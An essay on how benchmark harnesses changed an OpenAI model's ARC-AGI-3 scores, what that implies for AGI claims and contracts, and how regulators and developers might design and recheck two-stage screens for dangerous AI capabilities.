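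On the day OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%, each from a different harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a harness as the software around a model that controls which tools it can use and what it remembers between requests. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI-designed features that preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

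| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher on the second harness with no extra reasoning than on the first with maximum reasoning. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI had explained the likely reason five weeks earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes but had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose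 from 13.3% to 38.3%.

If the pass mark had been set at 80% beforehand, Astra would have failed on the Standard harness and passed on the Provider Adapter harness. Any pass mark above 62.7% and up to 99.9% could have produced the same disagreement. At 99%, the result on the Provider Adapter harness would also have depended on the effort setting, because Astra scored 99.9% with high effort and 98.6% with maximum effort. At 50%, Astra would have passed on both harnesses, but only if the testers had chosen high or maximum effort on the Standard harness.

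The right harness depends on the decision. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms. TNW reports that many people, including its own journalists, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. Astra's score on that harness was 62.7%, which is the fair comparison and still a very large improvement. But someone who wants to rule out a dangerous capability should use the harness on which the model does best, since an attacker would. Any developer who pays for OpenAI's service can use the features behind the 99.9%.

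Other people can also build a better harness later. According to TNW, Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to completing every level with a harness from Nvidia. A developer who had approved the model based on its first score would have had to reopen the decision, even though the model hadn't changed.

The two organisations also disagreed about what a pass would mean. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had reached the benchmark's ceiling and, according to TNW, declared the AGI era on the strength of the score. ARC Prize agreed that Astra was a major advance. The model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, which surprised the test's designers, who had expected people to keep that advantage. But ARC Prize declined to call it AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it had said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed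 rules and clear goals, which the real world often lacks. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores for each model, with the harness labelled.

### When money depends on the verdict

A disagreement like this matters more when a contract depends on it, as OpenAI's contract with Microsoft did. Under terms the companies announced in October 2025, OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until an independent panel of experts verified that OpenAI had achieved AGI. Some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research would end at the same point, or in 2030 if that came first. OpenAI could declare AGI, but the panel had to agree.

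A panel is slower and less predictable than a pass mark, but it can ask why scores differ, and ARC-AGI-3 shows why the companies might prefer a panel. If the contract had set a pass mark of 80% on that benchmark, OpenAI would have had a financial reason to cite the score of 99.9% and Microsoft to cite 62.7%, both genuine results from the same independent tester. The contract would also have needed to specify the harness and the reasoning effort, and those choices could have become outdated within months.

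### A loose screen and then a battery

A pass-fail test for dangerous capabilities works best as the first of two stages. It should be sensitive enough to miss very few dangerous models, even though it will then flag many harmless ones. Developers can then use the full battery to decide which safeguards the flagged models need. A false alarm means some unnecessary testing for the developer, which is much less harmful than missing a dangerous model.

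A screen can be made more sensitive by flagging any model that meets at least one of several criteria. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests to catch the most capable models, and with the number of users to catch the most widely used ones. A screen might flag any model that crosses a compute threshold, does well on a short automated test, or has had a lot of specialised training in biology. The automated test could catch a model like GPT-5 that achieves more with less compute, and the training criterion could catch a small biology model. Each criterion adds false alarms. If three criteria each flag 10% of harmless models independently, together they flag 27%.

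This makes the screen more useful to a regulator than to a leading developer. A regulator may face hundreds of models, most of them small, and can use it to set nearly all of them aside. If a developer releases a few very capable models a year, a properly cautious screen will flag almost every one, so the developer might as well go straight to the battery.

Whoever uses the screen has to keep checking it. Heim and Koessler thought the American threshold needed review at least every couple of months. That is a sensible interval for the screen as a whole, but some events should prompt an immediate check, such as a new training method or a harness that sharply raises scores. The arrival of reasoning models in September 2024 would have been one. Each check should include running the full battery on models that the screen has cleared. Testing a random sample of them shows how often the screen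 wrongly clears a model, and the most capable models just below the line are the most likely to have been wrongly cleared.

One dangerous model among those checked should be enough to retire the screen. Take the earlier example, in which skipping the battery is worthwhile only if no more than 0.1% of cleared models are dangerous. A screen that just met this standard would produce a miss in a random sample of ten cleared models only 1% of the time, and in a sample of 50 less than 5% of the time. If a miss turns up in a sample that small, the screen is probably much worse than it needs to be. The developer or regulator should then go back to running the battery on every model, including those the screen had already cleared, until it has a better screen. (A miss among models picked for being close to the line is weaker evidence about the overall rate, but it shows that the line is in the wrong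 place.)

A screen can also become useless by flagging everything. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a given sum buys doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost about $3.6 million two years later, and many more developers could afford to cross the EU's threshold. Falling prices are therefore a reason to raise the threshold, but better training methods are a reason to lower it, because they make smaller runs more dangerous. The recital explaining the threshold, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, calls for the Commission to adjust it over time and supplement it with measures of capability. The threshold was still 10²⁵ after the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. The amendment delayed many duties for high-risk systems but, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026),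 left those for general-purpose models on schedule.
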